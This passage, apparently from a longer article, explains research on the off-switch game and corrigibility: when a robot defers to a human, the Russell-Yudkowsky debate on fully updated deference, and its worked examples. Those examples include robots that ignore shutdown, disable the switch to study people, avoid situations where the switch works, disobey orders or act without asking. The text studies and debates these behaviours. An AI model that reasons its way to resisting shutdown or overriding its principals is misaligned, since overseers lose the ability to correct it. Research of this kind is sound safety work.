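| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |

If the robot acts on its own judgement, it is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. It should therefore defer to the human only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. As the robot learns more about what she wants, it tolerates less error from her, even if her judgement has not got worse.

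This is dangerous if the robot has learned the wrong thing. After 14 coffees and 6 teas, the tea-drinker's robot put the odds that she prefers coffee at 43 million to one. If a wrong drink is as bad as a right one is good, the robot should let her veto the coffee only if she misuses the veto less than about once in 43 million times. It assumes she slips one time in ten, so it would pour the coffee despite her veto.

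The limit also depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good should still wait for a human who is wrong up to 34 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human's errors follow the Boltzmann formula, which makes her more reliable when more is at stake. With β = 0.2, she is wrong about 12 per cent of the time if the action is worth 10 or −10, but 45 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 or −1. A robot that is 80 per cent sure should therefore consult her in the first case but not the second. A biased human may not follow this pattern, since she could be consistently wrong about the decisions that matter most.

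For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula for the gain from waiting:

gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′ is how fast her probability of letting the robot act rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose, on average, if she made her corrections at random. If the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero, and waiting is best only if she never makes a mistake.

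One example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same pattern when the robot first has to estimate the human's utilities from what she communicates.

Designers might respond by making robots more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this would strengthen a robot's incentive to wait but make it less useful to the human. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior, and the loss from adding more uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

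### What disobedience can gain

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given at the start. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn from the human's orders. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, with weights θ.

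The robot's autonomy advantage is the reward it expects to gain over simply following orders. If the robot's model is right and it acts on its posterior mean estimate of what the human wants, this advantage is never negative, and it stays at zero only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, the robot obeys only her best orders. A human who makes more errors eventually gains more from a disobedient robot, but the gain takes longer to appear because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

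These results change if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but they still gained the full advantage eventually.

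For example, suppose a woman orders a slow, expensive route because it is quiet, but the robot considers only time and price. Her order can't be the best one under any weights that favour speed or economy, so the robot treats it as a mistake. It may disobey even her first order. Milli and colleagues warn that a robot's autonomy, which can be an advantage, can easily leave the person worse off than obedience would.

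One proposal is a cruder robot that ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the human's orders most likely. It is at least as willing to follow her first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ. A wrong β also doesn't affect its behaviour, because changing β only multiplies its estimate of θ by a constant, and the best action stays the same. The robot that is optimal under a perfect model has neither property.

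The cruder robot can also test its model. It obeys her first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action after learning from that order alone. If its choices often differ from her orders, its model is probably missing a feature and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

### When the error is in the robot's program

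The self-test catches only some mistakes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a robot that can't tell two actions apart, although one is better than the other. The robot records the same action whichever one the human chooses. It predicts her perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot would permanently ignore her instruction to do so.

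Carey's main example is a robot whose reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that the robot doesn't know about. A safe plan is worth 1. A risky plan is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. With the sign error, the robot thinks the risky plan is worth 2 or 54. It prefers that plan whatever it learns about θ, so no instruction from the human can change its choice.

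In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, which reduces the average reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can't make up this loss. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates a reward of 0 for shutting down and at least 2 for carrying on.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can, and the average then becomes negative again.

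Carey considers two ways of making the robot less keen to avoid the switch:

- **A large reward for shutting down.** Working robots then shut down as well, so the human gets nothing.
- **A reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on.** A robot that has to pay a little to avoid the switch will leave it alone, but one that can gain a little, perhaps by using the switch's parts for something else, will avoid it.

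The theorems about deference assume that the robot has the correct posterior over θ, but in Carey's examples its posterior is wrong. He argues that a shutdown mechanism should be a small piece of code that people can verify separately, and that it should work even if the prior or the reward function contains serious errors. A probabilistic model of everything the human might want is much harder to verify.

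A robot running standard IRL can also resist correction even if it has no bugs, because of the inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe. The ceiling appears whenever every action that is best for the human's true goal is also best for some rival goal.

### Repeated play and costly questions

The original game lasts one round. Suppose instead that a household robot has 30 days of work ahead. It proposes to vacuum, which would be worth −1 a day to its owner, and she switches it off. Washing up would be worth +1 a day to her, but the robot hasn't proposed that yet. If it can ignore the switch, it does better by ignoring it, doing nothing today and proposing to wash up tomorrow. This disobedience does no immediate harm, and giving her a third answer, "not that, but stay on", can prevent it. Shutting the robot down would then mean that she wants nothing else from it.

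She also judges a 30-day plan less reliably than a single chore. The robot can ask about one small step at a time, but then it has to ask much more often, and each question takes up her time. A robot that asked before picking up every mug would be easy to stop but almost useless. In the earlier example, a robot that is 95 per cent sure gains only 0.5 by consulting a perfect human, so if each question lowers her payoff by 0.6, the robot should act without asking.

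These departures from strict obedience are fairly mild. The robot pauses when it should shut down, or acts without asking when it is confident about the action. Both are much less worrying than Carey's example, where the robot carries on with a disastrous plan.

### A human who knows less than the robot

Other researchers have changed what the game assumes about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes the assumption that her errors follow the Boltzmann formula. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) keeps her perfectly rational but lets each player know things that the other doesn't.

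In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot writes some code, and only the robot knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Value of running old-style code | Value of running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
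| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human has to judge the code without knowing whether it is old-style or new-style. She refuses on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average reward is 1. Even though she never reasons badly, the best plan is for the robot to run old-style code without asking her and to ask only about new-style code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average reward rises to 1.75.

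Giving the human more information doesn't always make the robot defer more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot always asks her. If she can see the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other immediately. The robot's questions are more informative if it doesn't ask every time, and her extra knowledge lets her make better use of them.

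Letting the robot and the human exchange a limited amount of information can also make the robot defer less. But if the robot can tell the human everything it knows, it can always leave the decision to her without losing any reward. The robot never needs to defer if she can tell it everything she knows.

One could object that a robot that bypasses her in these games still maximises her reward. Garber and colleagues reply that the reward in the model may leave out some of what she cares about. They also say they don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

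*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that even if each robot would accept correction on its own, a group of them may resist it, because each robot responds strategically to the others.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

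In the earlier example, suppose p is 0.6 and the human is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 5. If the robot instead disables the switch and studies her first, it will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. This would be worth 5.9, but disabling the switch and studying her takes away 0.5, which leaves 5.4, so the robot disables the switch. When its only alternative was to act immediately, the robot would have deferred to her at error rates of up to 40 per cent, but now it defers only at rates of up to 6 per cent.

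Researchers at MIRI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Their argument applies even if the human never makes a mistake, because a powerful AI may be much better than people at getting what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute, imagines an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch.

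The AI now knows that blue paperclips are wrong, which leaves two possibilities for what people want. Suppose they are equally likely, and that fully achieving the right one is worth 100. If the AI guesses, it gets 50 on average. If people would achieve 60 without it, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But if it resists being switched off, finds out which of the two they want and then makes it, it gets almost 100.

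Uncertainty therefore gives the AI a reason both to defer to people and to learn until it no longer needs to defer. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts as if its goal were fixed, as in Yudkowsky's example of the coin in a sealed box. If the AI can foresee this, it already has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

If designers made the AI believe that it can't learn what people want from their behaviour, it would also have no reason to trust how they use the off switch.

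### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

The essay includes a debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. They first disagree about whether anyone knows how to build such a system. Russell says the difficulty applies only to deep learning, and that future AI may combine it with methods that are easier to program. AlphaZero, for example, still relies on conventional search. Yudkowsky accepts that people can train systems to pursue simple goals in well-defined artificial environments, but he says nobody knows how to make one pursue real paperclips rather than a webcam image of them.

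They also disagree about how much it helps to give the AI a rule for learning values instead of the values themselves. The essay suggests that this only replaces the problem of getting the values right with the problem of getting the rule right. Russell compares this objection to dismissing a square-root algorithm because it isn't the square root of a particular number. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values, but objects that it doesn't help people switch the AI off. In his view, an AI with the wrong rule will pursue whatever values it learns from that rule, and even an AI with a perfect rule won't let people turn it off.

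Russell's main reply is that the paperclip example works only if the AI's prior gives zero probability to everything people really want, and no sensible designer would choose such a prior. An AI with a broad prior, he says, would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking before it is certain, once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering.

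Russell also points out that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with it. If it might do harm, for instance because the AI is blocking a railway line, the off-switch game applies again, and the AI should tell people that it plans to do nothing and let them decide. This reply works if people judge such risks perfectly. If they sometimes make mistakes, the same threshold applies as before, and an AI that trusts its own judgement more than theirs will keep blocking the line.

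Finally, Russell considers a prior that excludes the true reward but includes one very close to it. If maximising that nearby reward gives people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they are probably still much better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but he expects any learning rule people currently know how to state to produce a reward so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

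The theorems on nearly correct human models don't settle this last point, because none shows that a realistic error would lead an AI to a catastrophic goal. For example, people give a lot of evidence that they don't want to die, and an AI would need a very wrong model of them to miss it.

### Can the robot settle on a wrong reward?

The essay concludes that Russell's argument works unless an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's argument works.

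Suppose first that the true reward is among the robot's hypotheses, that its model of human error is right, and that the evidence can identify the reward. The robot may still refuse to let the human switch it off, but only when it has good reason to think that being switched off would be worse for her, as with the car that ignores the toddler. It also has good reason to be patient. With 1,000 days of work ahead, it should spend a day learning what she wants if this makes the rest of its work just over 0.1 per cent more valuable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is more to learn, but doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection.

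However, the evidence may not identify the reward. The robot that saw ten coffees and allowed for habit put the probability that the woman prefers coffee at 2/3. Suppose the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, so that pouring coffee is worth 3.3 on average. If her habit also governs the off switch, she will approve the coffee nine times in ten under every remaining explanation. Waiting is then worth only 3, so the robot pours without asking. It is still quite uncertain about her preference, but her decision wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

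If the robot's hypotheses leave out the right explanation, it can become certain of a wrong reward even when its software has no bugs. Berk's result implies this, and it happened to the tea-drinker's robot. Yudkowsky is therefore right that uncertainty does not guarantee deference. Russell is also right that the harm comes from a mistake in the robot's prior or in its model of the human, but deference matters most when designers have made such a mistake without noticing.

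Whether the woman can still correct the robot depends on how it interprets her protests. If it believes her when she says she prefers tea, it will change its mind once she has said so enough times. If it has concluded that she asks for tea only to be polite, it may not count her protests as evidence at all. Unless its design prevents this, a robot that can discount her choices can also discount her objections.

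A robot could be designed to defer to people without relying on its uncertainty about what they want. Nayebi (2025) proposes giving an agent five separate utility functions, including one for deference, instead of a single objective, and argues that the agent would remain correctable over many steps and when it sees only part of its environment. Like Carey's separate shutdown module, this design would let people stop a robot that is wrong about what they want.

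But a robot that obeys every order loses the benefit that Milli and colleagues found in disobedience. When the tea-drinker asks for coffee because it is nearer, the robot will bring her coffee, even if it has correctly worked out that she would rather have tea.
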